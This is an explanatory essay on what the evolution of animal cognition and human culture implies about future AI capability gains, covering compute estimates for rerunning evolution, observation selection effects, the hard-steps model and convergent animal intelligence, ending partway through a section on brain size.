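# What the evolution of cognition and human culture can tell us about future AI capability gains

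## The argument and the history it draws on

In evolutionary arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters use the history of animal brains and human culture to predict what machines will be able to do. Cognition grew greatly across animal lineages over several hundred million years, and the last stretch, from apes to humans, took only a few million. Human culture then accumulated knowledge at an increasing rate, while brains stayed much the same. Some forecasters conclude that large capability gains in AI (increases in the range or difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do) are plausible, and some draw much stronger conclusions.

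In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives the simplest version of the argument. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. If evolution could do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long, and so they probably will. The intuition, according to a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, is that evolution is slow, random and erratic, so intelligent people with a plan should get there much faster.

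Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that evolution produced human intelligence. The argument depends on the next step, that engineers can do the same before long. Whether they can do it soon is a separate question from whether they can do it at all, and needs its own evidence.

### Three conclusions

Writers often conflate three conclusions about AI: that machines can reach human ability (feasibility), that gains will come quickly (speed), and that gains will go far past human ability (extent).

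Showing that a method can create human-level intelligence doesn't show that it is fast or that it can be extended to create greater intelligence. Chalmers calls ordinary reproduction the standard method of creating human-level intelligence, and it plainly works. But it takes a couple of decades to produce an adult, and its long record of success gives no reason to expect it to speed up. It also can't be extended to create greater intelligence, since, as Chalmers remarks, better sex would not make the babies geniuses.

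Chalmers makes the same separation in his main argument. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that AI will exist, that people or machines will extend it to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each premise has its own timeframe, "within centuries" for AI and "within decades" for each later step. Someone can accept that AI will exist and reject the rest, or accept all three premises but think the timeframes are far too short. These definitions assume that one scale of intelligence fits every system, which Chalmers accepts for simplicity while admitting that a critic might reject it.

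### Who has used the argument

All three conclusions already appear in one early essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978). On feasibility, he noted that intelligence arose separately in vertebrates and in cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish), which suggested to him that it is easier to construct than people sometimes assume. On speed, he estimated that the computers of the day were about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system, and that advances in electronics could close the gap in ten years. If software kept pace, machines able to think as well as humans would begin to appear within the decade, and 15 years later they would fall to the price of a pocket calculator. On extent, he saw no reason to treat human equivalence as an upper bound. No such machine appeared within the decade, but this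 doesn't weaken the evidence from cephalopods, because he based the date on a hardware trend and an assumption about software.

Moravec was not the first to expect machines to surpass people. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had argued, from machine design rather than from evolution, that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Not everyone around Moravec was convinced by him. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) says that even a billion times the processing power would not guarantee human-level intelligence with the ideas of the time. It is unsigned, but the initials in the file name suggest that it is probably by the AI pioneer John McCarthy. Moravec continued to make his case, claiming in the web preview *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) that the capacity of computers had been growing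 about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did during human evolution.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the matter in a long series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson saw a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 per cent. Chalmers's paper followed in 2010. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) gave the feasibility argument numbered premises and raised the objection that every civilisation able to ask the question will find that evolution produced its ancestors, however unlikely that was. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) set out the speed argument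 from human evolution at length. More recently, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" method for forecasting AI used evolution to put an upper bound on the computation that might be needed to produce human-level intelligence. Current disputes are largely about whether training a neural network resembles evolution, a single human's upbringing, or neither.

### Selection, fitness and culture

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of those differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Variants that leave more descendants become more common, new variants arise among the descendants, and the process repeats. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky used stars to explain what is special about this process. Some stars burn longer or brighter than others, but they don't pass on their qualities, so nine billion years of star formation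 involved no cumulative search for better stars. Once copying with errors began, each round of trials started near the designs that had done well in the previous round.

An organism's fitness is its expected contribution of descendants to later generations. The definition uses the expected contribution because even a well-adapted animal can drown in a flood. Yudkowsky gives the standard arithmetic for a new mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a small fraction s. The mutation has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population rather than being lost by chance. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the size of the population. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage therefore has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading to every member, and takes about 768 generations to do so. At 25 years a generation, that is about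 19,000 years, which is longer than the history of farming.

This is the pace at which one mutation spreads. Many can spread at once, so evolution as a whole moves faster. But if mutation B helps only animals that already carry mutation A, selection cannot favour B much until A is common. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why human brains still look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains.

Selection pressure is how strongly differences in a trait affect fitness. According to the Price equation, if offspring inherit a trait z exactly, its average value changes in one generation by the covariance of z with fitness, divided by average fitness. The average therefore changes quickly when the trait varies widely and strongly affects fitness, and only by chance when the trait has no effect on survival or reproduction. In Yudkowsky's example, competition between humans is much more likely than competition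 between scorpions to be decided by better brains rather than better armour.

Natural selection does not favour intelligence as such, and over most of the evolutionary record it acted mainly on other traits. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain can use more energy and delay maturity, and that animals that tend to die young have little time for learning to make up for these disadvantages.

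Animals can pass on behaviour through culture as well as through genes. An animal that copies a foraging trick from its neighbour acquires it without waiting for a gene to evolve. Cumulative culture goes further, because people pass on knowledge and skill and improve them over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. For example, nobody who started with bare hands and a hillside of ore would make a steel saw in a lifetime. People who make saws build on what thousands of earlier smiths and miners left them.

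Moravec already described this process as self-reinforcing, because better communication, more wealth and more people allow more experiments and let ideas from different lines of inquiry be combined sooner. He doubted that modern humans are the most individually intelligent animal, and attributed human power to culture. The 1976 *Comments* reply that modern humans probably are. The disagreement matters for AI because the lessons for people building machines depend on whether humans' lead comes from better brains or from better inheritance of knowledge.

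### The record, with dates

The table below gives current approximate dates for the events mentioned most in these arguments. The date for each fossil species is the age of its oldest accepted remains, so new finds can move it earlier.

| Event | Approximate date | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems | 600 million years ago, perhaps earlier | Genetic estimates run older than the fossils; neurons may have evolved twice, once in comb jellies |
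| Human and chimpanzee lineages split | 6 to 8 million years ago | Estimates from about 5 to 10 million, depending on assumed mutation rates |
| *Australopithecus* | 4.2 million years ago | Which of its species, if any, led to *Homo* |
| Stone tools | 2.6 million years ago or somewhat earlier | A claim of 3.3 million years for finds at Lomekwi in Kenya |
| *Homo erectus* | 2 million years ago | Whether the early African fossils belong to the same species as the Asian ones |
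| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | Whether the oldest candidates, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, count as *Homo sapiens* |
| Farming | 11,000 years ago, in south-west Asia | Where the tending of wild plants ends and farming begins |
| Writing | 5,300 years ago | Whether Mesopotamia or Egypt came first |
| Industry | 250 years ago, in Britain | How abrupt the change was |

Hominins, the human lineage since its split from the chimpanzee lineage, have existed for little more than 1 per cent of the time since the first nervous systems evolved. Farming began in the last 4 per cent of the time since *Homo sapiens* appeared. These proportions make the speed argument appealing, and they would remain small under any plausible revision of the dates.

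Finer comparisons are less secure, and some dates in the older literature are outdated. Moravec's chart places the first neurons a billion years ago, well before most current estimates. Hanson's 2008 dates (about 600 million years ago for animal brains, 2 million for humans, 10,000 for farming and 200 for industry) are closer to them, though his "humans" begin with early *Homo*, long before *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky puts 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, while the dates above give about 2.2 and 1.7 million. The correction doesn't affect his argument, which requires only that the later interval was far less than ten times as long as the earlier one.

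He also raises a harder problem with his own argument, which is that anatomists chose these names by looking at bones. The table gives the time between one row and the next, but we cannot tell from dates alone how much cognition improved in that time.

### When an analogy counts as evidence

Two things can turn a similarity between evolution and AI into evidence, and one is a shared mechanism. Moravec compared AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people achieved it. The comparison is sound up to a point, because the same physics of lift applies to birds and aircraft. But aircraft went on to outfly birds because of their engines, as Moravec's own emphasis on power-to-weight ratio implies, and studying birds in 1900 would not have shown how much engines would improve. Even in this favourite example, then, the animals are evidence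 that flight was feasible but of little else.

The inference can fail outright where the mechanism differs. The 1976 *Comments* object to what their author took to be an argument for neural nets based on animals having them. Evolution can reach only some possible designs, so animals' use of neurons may reflect what evolution could reach rather than what works best. Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, which does not make the inference valid but does suggest that animals were a better hint than the objection allowed.

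The other source of support is a fair reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their outcomes are a guide to it. Psychologists call this reasoning the outside view, and it has a good record in familiar situations. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by planning the trips in detail. Hanson applied the outside view to AI. He treated the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry as four members of one class, each the start of a faster growth mode (a long period of roughly steady growth), and asked what a fifth would look like.

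Yudkowsky complains that everyone who forecasts AI from a reference class of past cases picks a different class. The futurist Ray Kurzweil placed advanced AI in the class of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. An online commenter placed it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have "a 0% success rate". Yudkowsky calls these disputes "reference class tennis". His rule is that the outside view becomes less reliable once the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other.

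He also borrows a point from the economist Robert Lucas, that an observed regularity may break when its causes change. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced Moore's law. If much faster minds took over the engineering, Moore's law would be a poor forecast of later progress.

Hanson answered that new theories about hidden causes are far too easy to invent, and that people should test them on familiar cases before trusting them on remote ones. He also gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that his own series would not continue roughly as before. Both men have a point, but both methods are weak here, because four transitions make a very small sample and their causes are at least as uncertain as the curves.

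How much this weakens the argument depends on the conclusion. A conclusion about feasibility requires only that brains and machines obey the same physics and that the evolutionary search that produced brains was not extraordinarily lucky. A conclusion about speed also requires that what was quick for natural selection will be quick for engineers, who search differently. Conclusions about how far AI could surpass humans can't rest on precedent, because no known animal has exceeded human ability in general.

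## Whether evolution's success shows that intelligence is easy to produce

Chalmers knew that his argument from evolution fails if evolution had to be very lucky. He notes that an opponent might say evolution needed help from some higher intelligence, non-mechanical processes, a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate, or "an enormous amount of luck". He responds by including the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" in the premise that evolution produced human intelligence, so that anyone who believes in extraordinary luck has to deny that premise. This clarifies where the disagreement lies, but it doesn't show how much luck there was. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case, and adds that every path to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult.

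Moravec thought that evolution needed little luck because life developed in stages, from amino acids to proteins, cells, organs and animals. The number of trials needed to find the best assembly of parts rises exponentially with the number of parts. If the search first settles small subassemblies and then combines them, the number rises exponentially only with the size of each stage. For example, if there are twelve parts and each comes in ten varieties, trying every combination takes a trillion trials, while settling four groups of three parts, one group after another, takes four thousand. Moravec concluded that if something evolved, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult.

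The saving occurs only if each group of parts is useful before the others exist. The dispute is over whether the path to human intelligence had such useful stages throughout.

### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument, both of which assume that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution to produce. In the scenario they call Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In the Hard Intelligence scenario, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develops human-level intelligence.

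Their argument from problem difficulty adds two steps: a problem that is non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers, and engineers will solve such a problem before too long. They grant the second step but not the first. Someone might accept the first out of optimism about human ingenuity, but the evidence for that optimism has to come from outside the history of life. If the optimism is strong enough, the argument becomes unnecessary, because very clever engineers could also solve problems that were extremely difficult for evolution. The argument is therefore useful mainly to people with moderate confidence in engineers, who think that deliberate design at least matches blind selection but do not already expect it to solve every problem.

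An evolutionary (or genetic) algorithm copies candidate programs with random changes, tests them, keeps the better ones and repeats. According to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, if computers could run as much evolution as took place among our ancestors, engineers could breed an intelligent program without needing ingenuity or an understanding of how it worked. The other premise is that computers will soon be fast enough, which can be checked by calculation.

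### The cost of rerunning evolution

Engineers have electricity and ready-made chips, so they can skip most of what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count only the period since nervous systems appeared, which they round up to a billion years. They count neurons rather than animals because testing a candidate brain plausibly means simulating its growth, learning and thought. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous for smaller insects, they would have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10²⁵. Humans add little to this total, since before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

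The amount of computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Very simple models use about 1,000 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to simulate one second of a neuron's activity. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, uses 1.2 million. Dividing the neuron into many separate compartments multiplies that by another 1,000 to 10,000. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units can use 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the very simple models. Estimates therefore range from about 1 to about 10¹⁰ operations per second for each neuron.

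To fit a billion years into one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. Simulating 10²⁵ neurons at that speed takes 10³⁴ times the operations per second needed to simulate one neuron in real time. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper end follows from their factors, but the lower end does not. One operation per neuron per simulated second gives 10³⁴, and reaching 10³¹ would require neurons that need only one operation every 1,000 simulated seconds.

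The lower figure is probably a slip, since it also fits badly with their next claim, that a century of Moore's law would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, they would become about 10¹⁵ times faster in a century, which is just enough to reach 10³¹ but not 10³⁴.

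A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the corrected range is 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ total operations. With the printed lower end, the range would start at 3 × 10³⁸.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning software with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution. Evolution is one of her six biological yardsticks. In a passage quoted by Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, she estimates that the seven billion people now alive perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations per second. But there were far fewer humans for most of the past, so she assumes the average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, give her calculation as 10²¹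 animals alive at once, each performing 10⁴ operations per second, over 10¹⁶ seconds, for a total of 10⁴¹ operations.

Her estimate for all animals together is 10²⁵ operations per second, the same total that Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count gives if each neuron performs one operation per second. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because both totals rest on guesses, hers about worms and theirs about flies, multiplied by the number of worms in her case and a smaller number of insects in theirs. Shulman and Bostrom's total would also be ten billion times higher with the most detailed neuron models.

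| Estimate | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Largest known training run, according to Epoch AI | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's medians from scaling up neural networks | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, lower end recalculated | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

No real training run comes close to these totals. Cotra's anchor is about 200 trillion times larger than the run in the table, which trained xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a run would reach the anchor about 20 years after Grok 4, and the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range after about 36. Newer models have probably exceeded Grok 4, but even a run a hundred times larger would shorten the wait by only three years. The bigger uncertainty is whether fivefold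 growth can last for decades, since it is several times faster than the hardware trend in Shulman and Bostrom's paper and depends on companies spending more and more.

Cotra's own projections were slower. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, her model does not reach a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI until about 2090 when it uses the evolution anchor alone. That date may be somewhat too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a 2025 review by John Crox, which found that she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation.

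### Why the total is at most an upper bound

Natural selection is a wasteful way of producing intelligence, so engineers would probably need less computation than evolution used. Cotra gave the evolution anchor, which assumes they would need as much, a weight of only 10 per cent, and Ahuja and Schmidt call it a "soft upper bound". Much of natural selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. A lineage can also become stuck with a design that no small change would improve, whereas an engineer would notice the problem and try something else. Engineers could also give their candidate systems a graded series of intelligence tests, which no natural environment provides.

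Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding this waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good way to choose between these figures. Saving 25 orders of magnitude would bring even their highest total down to about the size of the Grok 4 run, but saving 5 would leave even their lowest total several billion times larger than that run.

The total also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Ahuja and Schmidt collected critics' estimates of this. Sempere's, which start at about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, are negligible beside 10⁴¹. Another critic, who blogs as meanderingmoose, wanted to simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule and estimated 10⁶⁰. Ege Erdil calculated 10⁴⁵ from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun and the least energy that an operation can physically use. Ahuja and Schmidt thought that minimum was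 unrealistic for living things. When they replaced it with the efficiency of the human body, his estimate fell to 2 × 10⁴⁰.

These figures differ so much because the critics disagree about how realistic the simulated world has to be. Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for breeding intelligence is unlikely to be the one that copies nature most closely, and an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would avoid most of the computation. But nobody has bred general intelligence in such an environment, so the claim remains untested.

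They conclude that the argument from evolutionary algorithms probably fails, because it depends on efficiency gains that nobody can estimate. Their total is also an upper bound only if evolution needed just one planet to produce intelligence. If evolution succeeds on one Earth in a million, an engineer would have to rerun it about a million times, which adds six orders of magnitude to the total. Ahuja and Schmidt's criticisms include a correction of up to that size, again from Erdil, which would raise Cotra's anchor to as much as 10⁴⁷. The argument from problem difficulty depends on the same assumption about luck, so it has the same problem.

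### Observers always find that evolution succeeded

Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compare intelligence with sonar. Both evolved on Earth within four billion years, but this does not show that they are about equally hard to produce. People would find that intelligence had evolved even if its evolution were almost impossible, since otherwise nobody would be there to look, whereas they would not expect to find sonar in bats and dolphins if it were almost impossible to evolve. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can see only the kind of world that produces observers.

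Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main proposals with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of these people knows the set-up and learns that her room is among the first ten. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

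Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she reasons as if she were a random member of her reference class, the group of existing observers that counts for this purpose. Before learning her room number, she gives heads and tails equal odds. She is certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but has only a 1 per cent chance of being there if it landed tails. Once she learns that her room is one of those ten, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. She then starts out thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Her room number favours heads by the same factor, so she ends at even odds.

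The two assumptions give very different results for evolution. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member finds that evolution produced its ancestors, whether this happens on one planet in ten or one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The fact that humans evolved therefore does not change the odds between these possibilities. By contrast, if sonar exists either on every planet like ours or on 1 per cent of them, finding it here multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by 100.

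Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence for Non-hard Intelligence, which would produce about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as Hard Intelligence would. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve. But SIA does not favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Humans appeared late on a planet with no sign of aliens nearby, and fewer observers would be in that position if intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere.

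Few people will want to base a forecast on SIA. Someone who accepts it and gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in one. SIA also gives great weight to the idea that we live in a computer simulation, since simulated observers could be so numerous, and in that case the lack of visible alien civilizations might not be a fact about the real universe. The conclusion that intelligence is easy to produce rests almost entirely on SIA rather than on fossil evidence. Anyone who prefers SSA has to look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort, and the best candidates are the timing of evolutionary events and the abilities of other animals.

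### What the timing of evolution can reveal

Intelligence took about four billion years to evolve on Earth, which will probably stay habitable for about another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter found this near-match suspicious, because there is no obvious reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the time a planet stays habitable. The typical time is therefore probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, intelligence would usually appear early. It appeared late on Earth, so Carter inferred that the typical time is much longer and that Earth is one of the few planets where intelligence happened to evolve in time. Shulman adds that if intelligence had arisen in the first 1 per cent of the habitable period, that would have been strong evidence that it evolves very easily.

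Carter's reasoning led to the idea of a hard step, an evolutionary transition expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. On planets where all the hard steps happened, they are evenly spaced on average, even if some are much harder than others.

To see why, suppose that n hard steps must happen in order during a habitable period of length T. Each has a constant chance of happening per year once the previous one is complete, and the expected waits, m₁, m₂ and so on, are all much longer than T. The chance that a step with an expected wait of m years takes any particular number of years is about 1/m, as long as that number is much smaller than m. The probability that the steps take a particular series of times is therefore about 1/(m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ), which is the same for every series that fits into T. So among planets where all the steps happen in time, every such series is equally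 likely, whatever the relative difficulty of the steps. The n steps divide T into n + 1 stretches, counting the time left over at the end, and by symmetry each stretch averages T/(n + 1).

The difficulties do affect how many planets succeed, because the chance of completing all the steps is about Tⁿ / (n! × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ).

Hanson illustrated this with locks. In a small version of his example, a burglar has one hour to open two locks by trial and error, one after the other. The first takes 10 hours on average and the second takes 1,000. His chance of opening both in time is about 1 in 20,000. When he succeeds, each lock takes about 20 minutes on average, leaving about 20 minutes to spare. If the second lock took a million hours on average instead, his chance would fall to 1 in 20 million, but successful attempts would still average about 20 minutes per lock. Someone who heard only about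 the successes could not tell from these times which lock was harder.

The time left in Earth's habitable period gives a clue to the number of hard steps. If that period is 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, the remainder is a fifth of the total, which is the average expected with four hard steps. There could have been more, but the chance that the last would come as early as it did is 21 per cent with seven steps (0.8⁷, the figure Hanson obtained) and about 1 per cent with twenty. The evidence therefore counts strongly against hypotheses that intelligence required dozens or hundreds of hard steps. It doesn't limit how improbable each step was, so a single step could be as improbable as Hard Intelligence requires.

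The same model applies to the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last occurred in that period. The other six would have fallen at random over the roughly 4.4 billion years before it, so the chance that any of them also fell within those 6 million years is about 6 × 6/4,400, or 0.8 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer with high confidence that the period contains at most one hard step. They can't rule out one, because observers who ask these questions may appear soon after the final hard step, whenever it happens, and a recent final step would then be no coincidence.

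*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online essay, depends on this possibility. It proposes that human intelligence has an "easy" part, which ordinary selection can improve, and a "hard" part, which appeared by sheer luck in a chimpanzee-like ancestor. Selection then quickly adapted the easy part to the new hard one. If so, designing human-level AI from scratch may be computationally intractable, and people would have to copy the hard part from the brain. The timing is consistent with this proposal, but also with there having been no hard step between apes and humans. The essay's main reason for believing in the hard part is that designing intelligence loosely resembles certain problems that known methods can't manage once the problems get large. Even a close resemblance wouldn't settle whether human-level intelligence is already too hard to design. The author later added a note calling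 the essay's treatment of selection effects oversimplified.

The model also misses one kind of luck, which Shulman and Bostrom describe. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, but perhaps only a few early designs can grow into something like a human brain. If the first design to appear fills the available niches and shuts out the others, observers will arise only on planets where that design was a good one. Evolution on those planets would follow an ordinary-looking schedule, so observers couldn't detect their luck from the dates of evolutionary events. Shulman and Bostrom note that engineers might run into similar dead ends but can more easily switch approaches.

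Biologists and philosophers have since disputed whether there were any hard steps. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare*, combined the dates of several transitions, including the origin of life and of complex cells, with deliberately vague starting assumptions about how long each should take. They concluded that the expected waiting times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The derivation above is a reason for caution about the "many orders of magnitude". Once a waiting time is much longer than the habitable period, the dates fit an even longer one equally well, so the estimated size of the gap depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

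Mills, Macalady, Frank and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Reassessment of the "Hard-Steps" Model for the Evolution of Intelligent Life* that there may have been no hard steps. For much of Earth's history, its surface could not support complex animals, for example because it had too little oxygen. They suggest that each transition had to wait until the environment permitted it, which would explain humans' late arrival without appealing to luck. A transition that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out, or the first lineage to make it may have prevented others from following. The proposal undermines the hard-steps derivation, which assumes that each transition had a constant chance per year. It does not establish that the transitions were easy once conditions allowed them, because one planet's history is compatible with evolution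 with or without hard steps.

For AI, it matters which transitions were hard. If the unlikely ones were the origin of life and of complex cells, intelligent aliens would be rare, but those steps would not make AI harder to build, because engineers already have computers. The objection is most serious if the evolution of brains depended on luck.

### Animals that became clever separately

Other animals can help show which steps in our evolution depended on luck. A selection effect guarantees that observers will find every necessary innovation in their own ancestry, but not that they will find it in another lineage too. When the same ability evolves independently in separate lineages, which biologists call convergent evolution, that is therefore evidence that the ability was not very hard to evolve.

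The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have large central nervous systems and good memories, and they sometimes use tools. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl, probes the bowl and retreats several times, then returns and pulls the cork. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, reportedly used mud to silence the bells their owners had hung on them so that they could steal bananas at night.

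Some of this evidence, unlike brain size and neuron counts, is anecdotal, and a single clever act may reveal little about an animal's general ability. But the broad pattern does not depend on any one anecdote. Complex learning and tool use evolved several times from very simple beginnings, so getting from the first nervous systems to the most intelligent non-human animals probably did not require extraordinary luck unique to our own lineage.

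Luck could still have entered before that stretch or after it. The common ancestor already had neurons, so if neurons were extremely unlikely to evolve, all its descendants benefited from the same luck. The ancestral worm may also have had some less obvious feature that made large brains possible in octopuses, crows and humans alike. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which were already present in a common ancestor. Some biologists think neurons evolved separately in comb jellies. If so, neurons are less likely to have been the lucky step, but a less obvious feature could still have been.

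No animal outside the human lineage has reached human-level ability, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that such ability is hard to evolve. The first species to develop technology is likely to occupy the niche and drive out its rivals, as humans may have done to their closest relatives. It would therefore usually be the only such species, even if the final steps to human-level ability were easy. It is also unclear whether octopus or crow brains could be extended at all. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat people at chess with methods that do not carry over to much else.

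Shulman narrows the question to three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve once there are nervous systems. There may be a hard step between clever animals and humans. Or the common ancestor may, by luck, have had an unusually extensible kind of brain. The existence of clever animals does not favour any of these over the others. It is evidence against a fourth possibility, that evolution needed great luck to get from worms to crows. Anyone who had taken that possibility seriously should now think it less likely overall that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve.

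The survey *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accepts Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument", and describes the octopus, crow and elephant as unbiased evidence. This is true of abilities that arose after the lineages separated, but not of anything they all inherited. Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion is also modest. The support for easy evolution is very strong under SIA, but they call it mixed and "perhaps moderate" under SSA.

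### Hard for evolution, easy for engineers

Even if the objection succeeds completely, and human intelligence was a fluke that no other planet within reach has repeated, that would not show that AI is out of reach. Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are relatively hard for evolution to create but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. Selection usually favours a change only if it helps the animal that carries it, and a tenth of a jet engine would not help any animal. Engineers, by contrast, can work from a theory, spend years on parts that are useless until the whole is finished, and study brains that already work.

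As Shulman notes, engineers also have disadvantages, because they have far less time than evolution had and can make far fewer trials. Foresight may also help them more with some problems than with others. For example, they built supersonic aircraft within half a century of the first powered flight but still cannot build a housefly.

The reply also weakens evolution as evidence, because the more engineering differs from natural selection, the less we can infer about engineering from natural selection's success or difficulty in producing intelligence. If intelligence was easy for evolution to produce, and engineers can search at least as well as random mutation does, then it should not be extremely hard for them. If it was hard for evolution, engineers might find it either hard or easy, and the way to find out is to look at how AI research has gone.

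## What larger brains have bought across animal lineages

Animals with larger brains tend to be cleverer, and people who expect larger neural networks to be more capable sometimes cite this as support. But there are exceptions. An elephant's brain is three times as heavy as a human's, and ravens match great apes on several tests with brains that weigh about 14 grams. So before asking how much ability a larger brain brings, we have to decide whether to measure its size by mass, mass relative to the body, or number of neurons.

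### Brain size and body size

Larger species have larger brains, but brain mass increases more slowly than body mass. Biologists describe the relation with a power law, E = kPᵃ, where E is brain mass, P is body mass, and k and a are constants fitted to a set of species. The psychologist Harry Jerison popularised a version for mammals with k = 0.12 and a = 2/3, with masses in grams. It predicts that a mammal eight times heavier than another will have a brain four times heavier.

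The encephalization quotient (EQ) is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass predicted from its body mass. The formula predicts a 204-gram brain for a 70-kilogram human, but the actual brain weighs about 1,500 grams, so the EQ is 7.4. A five-tonne elephant has a brain of about 4.6 kilograms, compared with a predicted 3.5 kilograms, so its EQ is 1.3.

Humans rank first by a wide margin on this measure, which is much of its appeal. It is based on the idea that some brain tissue runs the body and any surplus is available for thinking. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) points out that capuchin monkeys have much larger EQs than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests. A meta-analysis she cites found that absolute brain size predicts the cognitive abilities of non-human primates better than relative size does.

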